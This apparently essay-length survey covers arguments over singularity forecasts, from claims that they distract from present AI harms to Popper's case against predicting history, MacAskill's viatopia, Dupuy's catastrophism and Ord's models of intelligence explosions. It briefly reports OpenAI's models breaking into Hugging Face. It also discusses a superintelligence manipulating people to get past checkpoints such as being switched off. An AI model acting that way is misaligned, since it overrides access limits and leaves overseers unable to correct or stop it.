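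Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin made a similar argument in Communications of the ACM, not long after a computer had beaten the world champion at Go. They thought the case for danger from superintelligence rested on "mere logical possibility", whereas automation was a real threat to jobs. They cited reports that automation might eliminate up to half of all jobs in some Western countries over the next few decades, which is also a forecast. Critics who contrast present harms with speculative ones often rely on a nearer or more familiar forecast, and should be ready to defend it as one.

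In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the usual argument that alarm about superintelligence takes attention from these problems. They break it into four supposed effects of talking about human extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives who want to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for machines that don't exist. For each effect, they ask whether it has occurred, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment did rise, for example, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Against the claim about politicians, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

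They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so they are not all disinterested. The California example is also weaker than it looks. Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks, but legislators had still spent time on it that they could have spent on something else.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* draws the opposite conclusion from the record, that political energy goes to speculative systems. It cites governments' proposed duties for the developers of very large models, Britain's taskforce on extreme risks, and the section of the European Union's AI Act on risks from the most general models. But it acknowledges that the EU law also tries to regulate present harms. A list of measures cannot show which concern gets more effort, let alone that one took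 effort away from the other. Showing that would require comparing the staff, budgets and legislative time given to each, and estimating how officials would otherwise have used them.

The predictions may draw institutions' attention from present problems even if they don't make individuals less concerned about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, mentions an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about current harms. The review notes that this leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Dividing a ministry's limited staff between two problems is harder than worrying about both.

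Reducing present harms doesn't conflict with reducing the risk of extinction when one measure does both, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that rules against present harms may do so. A hospital that tests a diagnostic program before relying on it, and has its doctors practice without it, guards against the errors that Dennett feared. It also gains experience in limiting a machine's authority, which would be even more valuable with a machine that could outwit its users. Dennett evidently came to think both dangers deserved attention, or at least that the risk of extinction was more than a legend. He signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), asked the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

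Some remedies for AI's present problems might do little to prevent extinction. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias from training data. Some critics argue, however, that AI could destroy humanity only through human recklessness, so curbing recklessness would make separate work on extinction unnecessary. The reply is that someone has to study the catastrophes to find out which kinds of recklessness would lead to them.

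### Leaving the problem to a future machine

People might also accept that a present problem is serious and still not act, because they expect a future machine to solve it cheaply. Econlib's suggestion that growth could make pension costs and global warming look trivial carries this danger. Showing that a forecast had this effect would require evidence that someone held back because of it and would otherwise have acted. An official who cites future AI as the reason for a delay may have wanted only to avoid the expense.

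Waiting is not always foolish. Suppose that solving a problem now costs C, that it does damage H in every year of delay, and that a machine able to solve it for nothing will arrive in T years with probability p. If the machine doesn't come, people have to pay C after all. Leaving aside interest, waiting is cheaper on average only if

p × C > H × T.

If the problem costs $8 billion to solve and does $1 billion of damage a year, waiting five years makes sense only if the machine is more than 62.5% likely to arrive on time. Waiting ten years doesn't make sense even if the machine is certain to arrive, because the damage would cost more than solving the problem.

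Confidence in a prediction matters much more for deciding whether to postpone work on a present problem than for deciding whether to take precautions, since a one-in-ten chance that a singularity will solve the problem rarely justifies neglecting it now. Replacing a wide range of predicted dates with a single confident one does little to strengthen the case for safeguards, but it may make postponement look reasonable when it isn't. The argument for postponement also assumes that people can still solve the problem later, which is false for an extinct species or a patient who has died.

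### When the outcome seems settled

Fatalism is the belief that no effort will change what happens. It differs from postponement, in which people expect the problem to be solved. In 2007 Nordmann found an example of fatalism in a *Guardian* headline saying that there was no stop button in the race to re-engineer human beings. He complained that the article treated technology as a force of nature, when people decide what to invest in and what to adopt.

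Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds something similar in two 2024 essays, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten thousand, and Amodei hedges far more. But Barkett argues that both men present AGI as the next stage of human progress and their companies as indispensable to it. Neither mentions slower development or development by other institutions, so neither has to argue against them. A reader who accepts the story will think of those alternatives as outdated rather than wrong.

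That claim is about how two essays work, and Barkett acknowledges that a close reading cannot show how audiences respond; they may be persuaded or irritated. To test whether such texts cause fatalism, a researcher could give some people a text that calls AGI inevitable and others a text that calls it a choice, and compare how willing they are to support a law, join a campaign or plan for their own future. A forecast might just as well stir people to action, and *AI 2027* has two endings in the hope of doing so. Farrell could answer that two endings still offer a very narrow choice.

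Fatalism also doesn't follow from the forecast. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a popular argument that people would pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could destroy them, and could stop at any one by declining to build it, refusing it weapons or switching it off. They doubt that the later checkpoints would work, since a machine cleverer than people could probably manipulate them or find its own resources. This objection doesn't apply to the earlier checkpoints, and many of those who warn of extinction rely on them when they call for a pause. Anyone who believes that control will be lost once the machine exists has more reason to act before then.

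Vinge's argument from competition is a better basis for fatalism, because it explains why people might see a checkpoint and still go past it. But it would justify giving up only if rivals could never enforce an agreement, which Vinge doesn't show.

### Doubt as a political tool

Critics often add that talk of superintelligence benefits the companies that build AI, since it makes their products sound powerful and draws scrutiny away from the harm they do now. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, pointed out in 2018 that doubt about superintelligence can be just as useful to these companies. His paper "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", included in Logan and Braga's collection *AI and the Singularity* (2020), distinguishes skeptics who want to understand the subject from those who want another result, such as weaker regulation.

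His model is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s onwards encouraged the public to think that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer. Nobody had to prove that cigarettes were safe. It was enough to keep the question open, because governments hesitate to regulate a product while experts seem to disagree. Baum gives several reasons why the strategy might work even better for AI:

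- Many of the experts who could settle the question work for the companies that regulation would affect.
- Computer scientists have honest doubts of their own, which date from earlier periods when AI failed to live up to its promises. Companies could quote them without paying anyone.
- Nobody can run a safe test of a machine whose mere existence might be catastrophic, so the uncertainty is likely to last.
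- Some of the companies own the search engines and social networks through which people would follow the debate.

Baum found only hints that the danger he described had begun. Skeptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, and most of the debate was civil. He thought some academics might be protecting their field's reputation, since disappointed hopes had led to severe funding cuts in Britain after 1973. He also mentioned skeptical executives such as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, but treated the suggestion that Zuckerberg was protecting his business as conjecture. He allowed that companies might instead profess concern about superintelligence to look responsible, much as polluters advertise concern for the environment.

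If companies can profit from both alarm and doubt, showing that a view is convenient for them doesn't count against it. Their actions on present harms are more informative. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Facebook's parent company Meta, as saying that current problems with AI deserve our full attention. An executive who means this should welcome strict rules on privacy, misinformation and biased software, even where they cost the company money. An executive who says it but opposes those rules too is probably using present problems to avoid regulation aimed at future risks.

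## The case for treating the long run as open to human choice

Executives who play up superintelligence and those who play it down both invite the public to ask what technology will do to society. Asking this assumes that technology determines what happens to society, an assumption that Davis (2021) calls technological determinism and finds in both corporate promises about AI and dystopian fiction. Other writers think that the long run is undecided, and that people should act now so that they, or others after them, can still choose and correct course. They differ on whether a singularity is coming, and on whom they want to keep the future open for and why.

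### Heaven, Hell and Prevail

In *Prevail*, a chapter of his book *Radical Evolution*, the American journalist Joel Garreau (2005) compares three scenarios that all start from what he calls the Curve, the exponential improvement of genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology. In the Heaven scenario, which he associates with Ray Kurzweil, these technologies conquer disease and poverty sooner than almost anyone expects. In the Hell scenario, they cause a disaster that people cannot stop. Garreau associates this scenario with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in *Wired* in 2000 that the new technologies could make humans an endangered species.

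In Prevail, the technologies may improve as fast as Kurzweil says, but human affairs do not follow the Curve. They proceed unevenly, with reversals, as they always have. Prevail therefore differs from a compromise between the other two, because someone who expects a mixture of good and bad results may still think that the mixture is settled in advance.

Garreau uses scenarios to reveal people's assumptions. Believers in Heaven and Hell both assume that anyone with enough logic and evidence can reliably project human destiny. Believers in Prevail assume that even a smooth curve of technological progress would be little help in predicting what people do with the technology. Garreau's example is the followers of Thomas Malthus, who expected industrial development to end in starvation, but the problem turned out to be obesity. Inventors who promised paperless offices made a similar mistake about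 how people behave.

He also appeals to history, writing that people have often muddled through against forces that seemed inevitable because ordinary people rose to the occasion. This is weaker support than it looks, because only a species that has survived its past crises can look back on them, and the next one could still kill it.

Garreau doesn't explain how people will prevail, and he admits that unkind readers will say he is counting on a very large miracle. He also warns against ignoring scenarios that seem unlikely, because improbable events with huge effects, such as the attack on Pearl Harbor, are the ones that shock people. His preference for the Prevail scenario is therefore no reason to ignore Bill Joy's warnings.

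### Links between people

The fullest version of Prevail comes from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality. Lanier accepts that computer chips are improving exponentially but doubts that their effect on society is growing exponentially. He points out that nobody has a unit for measuring the sophistication of the United States Constitution, although it has guided the country since the days of the horse and cart.

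He considers three measures of progress, which he calls ramps. The first is technical and economic advance, which he rejects because it treats people as if they could be reduced to numbers. The second is moral improvement. He thinks it exists, but that people who are sure what goodness is tend to force it on everyone else. The third, which he prefers, is connection: the number, quality and variety of ways in which people can reach one another. It begins with spoken language and continues through writing, drama, printing, the telephone and the Internet.

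On this measure, a new device doesn't count as progress until people use it to do something interesting together. Garreau gives the example of the Philippines, where crowds who summoned each other by cell phone helped to drive President Joseph Estrada from office in 2001. He also quotes the writer Howard Rheingold, who noted that terrorists were also using cell phones to coordinate attacks. This is a serious problem for Lanier, because a murderous gang may be very closely connected. He needs some moral standard to explain why such a gang isn't progress, but he has already set morality aside as a measure.

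Lanier also thinks people can lose their freedom without any catastrophe. People who call an airline's automated phone line soon learn which words the machine can handle and stop using the others. Borrowers arrange their finances to score well on a crude credit-rating program. In each case, people adapt to the machine because they are more flexible than it is.

Lanier was less persuasive about software, which he expected to remain too unreliable to produce either Heaven or Hell. His critics replied that engineers would soon grow programs instead of writing them line by line. Language models have since shown that the critics were closer to the truth. But better machines do not refute Lanier's main claim, which is about what people do with them.

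Lanier wants the future to stay open indefinitely, for everyone who takes part. The religious scholar James Carse called this kind of activity an infinite game, which people play in order to keep playing rather than to win. But some people may not be able to take part. In his book, Garreau foresees a division between people who enhance themselves, people who choose not to, and "the Rest", who cannot get the technology at all. The future of the Rest would depend mainly on other people's choices.

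### A singularity that began with steam

Lanier doubts that a singularity is coming. Henry Farrell, who complained that singularity stories leave only two possible futures, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think one has been under way for two centuries. *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025) builds on a 2010 essay in which Shalizi declared that the singularity had already happened, that it was the Industrial Revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. It had everything that prophets of the singularity look for. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to predict where it would lead. Daily life changed beyond recognition, distance shrank, and people became dependent on machines.

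Farrell sees the mechanized factory, electricity, the computer and AI as stages of one "Slow Singularity" that is still going on, and he sets no date for its end.

Shalizi's list even includes vast inhuman systems for processing information. Markets and bureaucracies handle more knowledge than any person could, tend to spread, and can ruin people without any intent to do so. Farrell and Shalizi call them social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganizing relations among people. They take the idea from Herbert Simon, an economist, political scientist and AI pioneer, who reasoned that people can process only a little information and rely on outside arrangements to do the rest. A price lets a baker decide how much flour to buy without knowing anything about the harvest. A language model condenses a huge body of writing into something people can use, and like a price it leaves out most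 of the detail.

The details a standard leaves out can make some people richer and others poorer. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few standard grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators bought grain from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into a poor batch to lift it into a higher grade. Many farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how a technical-looking system was cheating them. Railroads and elevators made a national grain market possible, but people decided where one grade ended and the next began and who was allowed to mix them, and they could have decided differently.

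Farrell and Shalizi expect similar struggles over AI. If small, cheap models can do most of what the largest ones do, the economy is likely to be less centralized than if the largest keep a decisive lead. Officials in Beijing might use language models to monitor provincial officials, who might respond by filling the files with documents that lead the models to report good news. Nobody can tell from the technology alone which side will gain. Farrell and Shalizi also reject the idea that AGI could simply replace officials, an idea that encouraged recent cuts to the American civil service. Many official decisions involve aims that can't be compared on a common scale, even by a faster machine.

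David Wood, a British futurist who expects a singularity, thinks appeals to earlier ones avoid the subject. His website, Transpolitica, lists as flawed the argument that humanity will survive AI because it survived speech, writing, printing and steam. That objection is right when the comparison is meant to reassure, but Farrell and Shalizi use the comparison to ask who gained, who lost and how the losers fought back.

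I. J. Good's argument that machines could design better machines is harder for Farrell and Shalizi to answer. Engineers had to make each improvement to the steam engine, which gave workers decades to form unions and governments decades to write factory laws. If machines made the improvements, institutions might have only months to respond. Farrell and Shalizi treat this as a guess about technology that does not exist. They may be right, but their confidence that institutions will go on shaping the outcome depends on their being right about this.

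The comparison also shows that any one person may have little choice even when the future is open. An Illinois farmer in 1870 could fight over how wheat was graded, but he could not choose a world without railroads.

### Prediction as a bid for power

When groups with different interests struggle over a technology, they can use forecasts as weapons. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) argues in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* that many predictions about society are used this way. Such predictions can be self-fulfilling. When an executive says his product will be the most important in human history, customers who believe him buy it and so help make the statement true.

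Véliz says that most predictions contain "veiled orders", and that people who believe them uncritically are obeying in advance. The phrase "obeying in advance" comes from the historian Timothy Snyder, who used it to describe people who give an authoritarian ruler what he wants before he asks. For example, an executive may frighten the public with his own invention, then offer to control it if the public gives him more power. Noema makes the related point that the people who prophesy superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it.

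She therefore recommends asking who is making a prediction, what evidence they have and who gains if others believe it. These are good questions, but the answers don't always give reason to doubt the prediction. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Whether or not his forecast is right, he was not selling a product. A forecast may also be true even when the person making it gains from others believing it.

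Her argument works best for predictions that need the public's cooperation. She points out that camera glasses have already failed in the market once and that consumers can make them fail again. The argument works less well where a few companies or governments can go ahead without the public. It doesn't work at all for predictions like weather forecasts, where disbelief has no effect on the outcome. A warning of catastrophe may even turn out false because people believe it and take precautions.

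Véliz also says the question is how dangerous the people and companies behind AI are, not how dangerous AI is. People are responsible, but no executive had to order OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, so someone who examined only the managers' motives would have missed that danger.

She wants AI that uses less energy, makes fewer things up and respects its users' autonomy, in a society where people can protest anonymously and talk to their doctors in private. She would stop or slow AI only where it relies on surveillance and prediction. She wants to keep options open for citizens and consumers, who now mostly choose among products that someone else has designed. These are her personal preferences, and a patient who hopes that AI will find a cure might accept more surveillance than she would. They would have to settle that disagreement through politics.

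### A singularity without a fixed date or outcome

People who expect a singularity can still reject certainty about it, as Wood does in *The Singularity Principles*. One chapter, which Transpolitica published as *The Singularity Shadow*, criticizes his fellow enthusiasts at length.

He thinks it reasonable to put the chance of AGI at about 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, but unreasonable to assign a high probability to a narrow range of dates. A software breakthrough could bring AGI forward, while the lack of one, war, disease or economic collapse could delay it. He compares people who insist on 2045 to the Bible scholars who predicted the rapture for 1843. He says such dates are unfounded and make observers fatalistic when they ought to be working on the conditions under which AGI arrives.

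Wood objects just as much to certainty about the outcome. Some enthusiasts assume that a supremely intelligent machine would also be supremely ethical, but he replies that people may not share a single set of ethics for it to adopt, and that a flawed machine could do great damage before it reached superintelligence. He considers unjustified pessimism equally dangerous because it also discourages people from trying to influence the outcome.

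Wood's third target is preoccupation, the view that nothing else matters much compared with the singularity. He describes a cartoon that circulated in 2020, in which a wave labeled COVID-19 approaches a city with larger waves of recession and climate change behind it. Someone later added two even larger waves, for bioterrorism and AI. Wood argues that people should not ignore the smaller waves and leave them for a superintelligence to deal with. A climate disaster could destroy society before AGI arrives, or leave it so divided that it builds AGI badly. It could also kill millions of people in the meantime, and singularity enthusiasts who seemed not to care would disgust everyone else.

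Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* lists 21 rules for developing powerful technology. They include questioning whether a goal is desirable, rejecting systems that nobody can understand, maintaining human oversight, and halting development if people do not uphold the principles. Wood says the same rules would help with both present and future dangers, which would answer much of the complaint about diverted attention. The claim is believable for rules this general, but also hard to test.

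The rule about halting keeps the most options open and is the hardest to apply. Someone would need the authority to stop a company, and its rivals would have to stop as well. Vinge's argument from competition is aimed at this kind of rule, and Wood's main answer is to build consensus and then write the principles into law.

### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill expects superintelligence to change the world more than electricity or the printing press did. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. In January 2026 he proposed a way to plan without knowing. He calls it viatopia and explains it in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*

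A viatopia is a state of society on course for an excellent future, whatever that future turns out to be. MacAskill compares it to the education of a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but can see that school will keep more choices open. He contrasts it with two other approaches. Utopians pick an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found their ideals repellent. Others fix the most urgent problem and then the next. Karl Popper, who also argued that nobody can foresee future knowledge, called this piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks it would fail when many enormous problems arrive together, because it gives no way to rank them. A government following it would have no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

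He suggests that a viatopia would have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe and the means to avoid war. It would keep many different futures possible, and its people would debate their values in a way that tended to let better arguments win.

His exact definition is rather different. Let V be the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one better than 99.99% of the ways in which things could go, judged from today. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least V/2. If extinction counts as zero, a society with an even chance of extinction and of the best outcome just passes:

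½ × V + ½ × 0 = V/2.

Few people would say that such a society had kept its options open. MacAskill gives another version for people who do not think value can be measured this way. It requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This version rules out the coin toss and fits his examples better. Options are not part of the definition in either version. He values them because they help a society reach a good destination.

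In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones after five years. Because the first terms were temporary, countries other than the United States found it easier to join.

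MacAskill also replies to Vinge's prisoner's dilemma. He argues that a government that sped up would have trouble hiding it from foreign spies, so rivals would face the choice repeatedly, and each could hold back as long as the others did. The United States, for example, could limit the power stations it builds each year and see whether China did the same. MacAskill admits that progress might become so fast that a country could cheat and get far ahead before anyone noticed, and that limits on software would be hard to enforce.

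His essay relies on a "we" that can discuss the future and agree on it. One reader commented that most people are unwilling or unable to hold the discussion he wants, and that expecting them to reach a consensus is itself utopian. His practical proposals raise the same difficulty. One way to slow an intelligence explosion is to keep a single country far enough ahead that it can pause, but he concedes that this could leave one group with enormous power. Delay would give governments and later generations more choices, but it would harm sick people who cannot wait.

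Garreau relies on muddling through, while MacAskill thinks the speed and scale of the change rule it out. The reasons for wanting openness also differ. Lanier's infinite game has no destination, whereas MacAskill's viatopia is a stopping place on the way to one. Another reader asked MacAskill whether a society should ever stop keeping its options open, since it might settle on a future that only seemed excellent. Lanier would presumably say it should not.

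### Dupuy's case for treating catastrophe as fate

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy disagrees with all these writers, who hope that people will take care of the future once they see that it is undecided. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argues that people can know a catastrophe is coming without believing it. He cites Henri Bergson, who recalled that until August 1914 a great war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. If a disaster is merely possible, people tell themselves that it won't happen. Dupuy therefore advises what he calls enlightened doomsaying, in which people regard the disaster as their fate, as fixed as the past, because only then will they act to prevent it.

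Treating a catastrophe as certain in order to prevent it looks like a contradiction. If the catastrophe is certain, trying to prevent it is pointless, and if people do prevent it, they acted on a false belief. Anyone who knows that the belief is meant to prevent the catastrophe will also find it hard to hold. The prophet Jonah had this trouble when he announced that Nineveh would fall. The people repented, and Jonah was furious that God spared them.

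Dupuy's answer begins with the French government's economic plans after the Second World War. The planners tried to describe a future so attractive and credible that people would act in ways that brought it about. They treated the future as fixed, yet knew that it depended on how people reacted to the description. Dupuy instead wants a credible description of a repellent future. But if people believe a prophecy of doom, they will act to prevent it, and the prophecy will turn out false. He tries to avoid this problem by saying that people will escape their fate "barring an accident". His model is nuclear deterrence, which he thinks kept the peace because a war could always have started by mistake, so leaders never felt safe from it.

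This makes the argument consistent but somewhat weakens the case for invoking fate, because a catastrophe that will happen only by accident is a risk, and people can think about risks without believing in fate. An ordinary conditional warning, "this will happen unless you act", stays true when people heed it. Dupuy would say that the word "unless" lets them relax. He supports this psychological claim with history and philosophy more than with experiments. Other people might instead respond to talk of fate by giving up.

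A made-up example shows what he could gain and lose. Suppose that people respond to a forecast by taking precautions, and that if they believe the chance of disaster is p, the true chance becomes

q = 60% − p/2.

A forecaster who announces a 40% risk will be right, because the precautions people take will bring the risk to 40%. A forecaster who announces 100% will be wrong, but the risk will fall to 10%. The false forecast protects people much better, which is the best argument for Dupuy's advice. But if the disaster then fails to occur, people may start to halve every warning they hear. Announcing 100% again would then leave the risk at 35%, and an honest forecast of 40% would leave it at 50%, compared with 40% before anyone had exaggerated.

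Dupuy wants to keep options open for future generations, above all the option of existing, but he asks people alive today to act as though they had no options themselves. He also assumes that people who see a catastrophe as fated will try to prevent it. But a government that believes superintelligence is inevitable may conclude that it should build it first.

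## Whether a singularity can be forecast at all

A description of the future has to be credible before it can frighten people into preventing a disaster, as Dupuy hopes, or persuade a government to build superintelligence first. Some philosophers deny that anyone can credibly describe a future that depends on inventions nobody has made yet. Other critics accept that such forecasts are possible in principle but reject the growth assumptions behind predictions of a singularity.

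### Popper's argument against predicting history

Karl Popper gave the best-known argument of the first kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Historicism, as he used the word, is the belief that history follows laws from which a scholar can work out its next stages. Popper had concluded by 1935 that this was a fruitless method, according to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, but he later claimed to have refuted it for "strictly logical reasons". The refutation runs:

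1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history that predicts events as physics does.
5. Historicists are trying to build such a science, so their basic aim is mistaken.

The reason for the second premise is that predicting a discovery in full would amount to making it. If someone in 1900 could have stated the theory of special relativity that Einstein would publish in 1905, that person would already have discovered it.

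Popper was writing against doctrines such as Marxism. In *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review, Herbert Marcuse complained that Popper had defined historicism selectively enough to link it with totalitarianism. But Popper's argument fits Kurzweil closely. Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil traces his law of accelerating returns from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through the evolution of brains, to the mid-2040s, and calls the singularity our "destiny".

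The argument leaves room for some forecasts. Knowledge strongly influences history, but so do other things, and some of them change slowly. Demographers can estimate how many 70-year-olds there will be in 2050 because those people are already alive. The second premise is also about the content of discoveries. Nobody can predict what a laboratory will find, but a drug company that has tested thousands of compounds can estimate what share of the next thousand will fail. Popper accepted that a scientific theory can exclude some events, and denied only that it can narrow the possibilities down to one.

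People who are certain that no singularity will come have the same problem as Kurzweil, because they are predicting what researchers will fail to discover.

### Forecasting a machine that nobody knows how to build

In *The Black Swan* (2007), the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb illustrates the difficulty with a Stone Age thinker whose tribe asks him for a forecast. If he leaves out the wheel, he will miss nearly everything that matters, but if he can describe a wheel, he already knows how to make one. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage with approval and takes it as a call for humility.

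His colleague Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same idea. In a video that Häggström quotes, she sets aside misuse and accidents and considers scenarios in which AI becomes smarter than people. The usual argument is that machines will soon be able to build machines smarter than themselves. Hattiangadi replies that nobody can say exactly which operations this would take, because anyone who knew would have built such a machine already. She calls the prediction "purely speculative" and concludes that there is no rational basis for concern.

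Häggström's main objection is that this argument would apply equally to any technology that does not exist yet, not just AI. It would also leave economists with no rational basis for forecasting growth, since they expect most of it to come from new and better technology.

Häggström also gives an example from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford told an audience that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström argues that by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right to dismiss the idea, and Szilard and Einstein had no good reason to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in August 1939, when nobody had built one.

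The letter to Roosevelt is the less convincing half of this example. By 1939 physicists had split uranium atoms and knew that this released neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Hattiangadi could therefore accept the letter as well founded and still reject forecasts of superhuman AI. Rutherford's dismissal is harder for her to explain. In 1933 nobody knew how to release the energy, and Rutherford, a leading expert, inferred that the idea was hopeless and was badly wrong. But the example doesn't show how often such dismissals fail, because many confidently predicted inventions have never arrived.

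Hattiangadi also assumes that people must know which operations a machine needs before they can build it. But farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. Engineers now train language models without specifying the operations the finished model will carry out, so they might produce a machine smarter than themselves without being able to explain how it works.

Häggström finds her conclusion ambiguous. She may mean that superhuman AI by 2030 is too unlikely to matter, or that people should ignore it however likely it is. Not knowing how such an AI would be designed doesn't show that it is too unlikely to matter. Ignoring it regardless of likelihood would leave people to learn by trial and error, and they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

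Her argument does count against confident dates. A claim that superhuman AI is likely by 2030 needs more support than the observation that machines might build it. A careful physicist in 1933 could have put the chance of useful atomic power within twenty years at, say, one in ten. He would have needed some idea of how often people had learned to use a known store of energy, but not a design. He could not have named uranium as the fuel or 1945 as the year of the first bomb. Only this limit on details and dates survives from Popper's argument, so people can still assign rough probabilities if they have some evidence for them. For a singularity, that evidence usually includes an assumption about growth.

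### How growth could become infinite

Let A be some measure of AI's ability, and let c and φ be constants. Many models of an intelligence explosion come down to the equation

dA/dt = cA^φ.

The left side is the speed at which ability grows. The exponent φ determines how much existing ability helps. If φ = 0, existing ability doesn't help, and A grows at a constant rate. If φ = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so A grows exponentially, with each doubling taking the same time. If φ is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. At the end of that time A becomes infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

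The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how to find that time by adding up the time needed for every small gain. A gain of dA takes dA/(cA^φ), so if A starts at 1 and φ is greater than 1, the total is

t* = ∫₁^∞ dA/(cA^φ) = 1/(c(φ − 1)).

With c = 0.5, A becomes infinite at time 4 if φ = 1.5 and at time 20 if φ = 1.1. If φ = 1, the total has no limit, so A never becomes infinite. The equation gives these values along the way:

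| Time | A if φ = 1 | A if φ = 1.1 | A if φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 148 | 1,024 | infinite since time 4 |

At time 2, the curves in the first two columns differ by only about 5%, yet one becomes infinite at time 20 and the other never does. A measurement of progress at that point with a 10% error could not distinguish them. Even a forecaster who knew that φ was above 1 would need to know its value very precisely to predict the date, because lowering φ from 1.1 to 1.05 moves the date from time 20 to time 40.

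Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, A grows as a double exponential, which is finite at every moment. Kurzweil's model has this kind of growth. He chose 2045 because he judged that machines would by then be far enough ahead of human thought, and the date doesn't follow from the model's mathematics.

Ord calls the time one AI system takes to produce its successor the generation time. For ability to become infinite in a finite time, the generation time must also shrink towards zero. If it is always three months, there are only four generations in a year, and ability stays finite however large the gain from each. If the first generation takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years, and ability becomes infinite if each adds the same gain. Walsh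 applied the same series to the gains to show that self-improvement can stall, because ability approaches a limit if each gain is half the previous one.

### Why no real quantity becomes infinite

Computers need materials and energy, and both are limited. Each generation also takes some time, because signals have to travel through a chip and someone or something has to test the result. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. They expect the equation to stop matching reality before t*.

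In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano replied in a comment that human population had done so for most of history, with its annual growth rate rising from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that the rate could not keep rising forever, but asked whether economic growth still had room to reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity.

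Population also shows how such a forecast can fail. A 1960 model extrapolated accelerating population growth and predicted that the number of people would become infinite in 2026. Instead growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The model's curve fitted past growth but didn't reliably show when or how that growth would end.

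The equation can still be useful if it describes an important part of the process. If physical limits stop all growth when A reaches 10,000 in the example with φ = 1.5, the model is accurate until time 3.96. With time in years, A rises from 100 to 10,000 in about the last four months before the limit. That change would be abrupt for the people living through it, even though A never becomes infinite. To rule out an explosion, a critic therefore has to show that the limits are close to present ability, or that growth will slow long before it reaches them.

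### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, tries to show that growth will slow. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that they would then improve so fast and for so long that they ended up orders of magnitude beyond it. He considers this such an extraordinary claim that it needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to expect the opposite:

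- Good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and for less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, it runs only ten times as fast.
- Physical limits get in the way. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
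- Ability grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements.

He supports the last point with a calculation. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware has to say computers became 33 million times as intelligent, and explain what that means.

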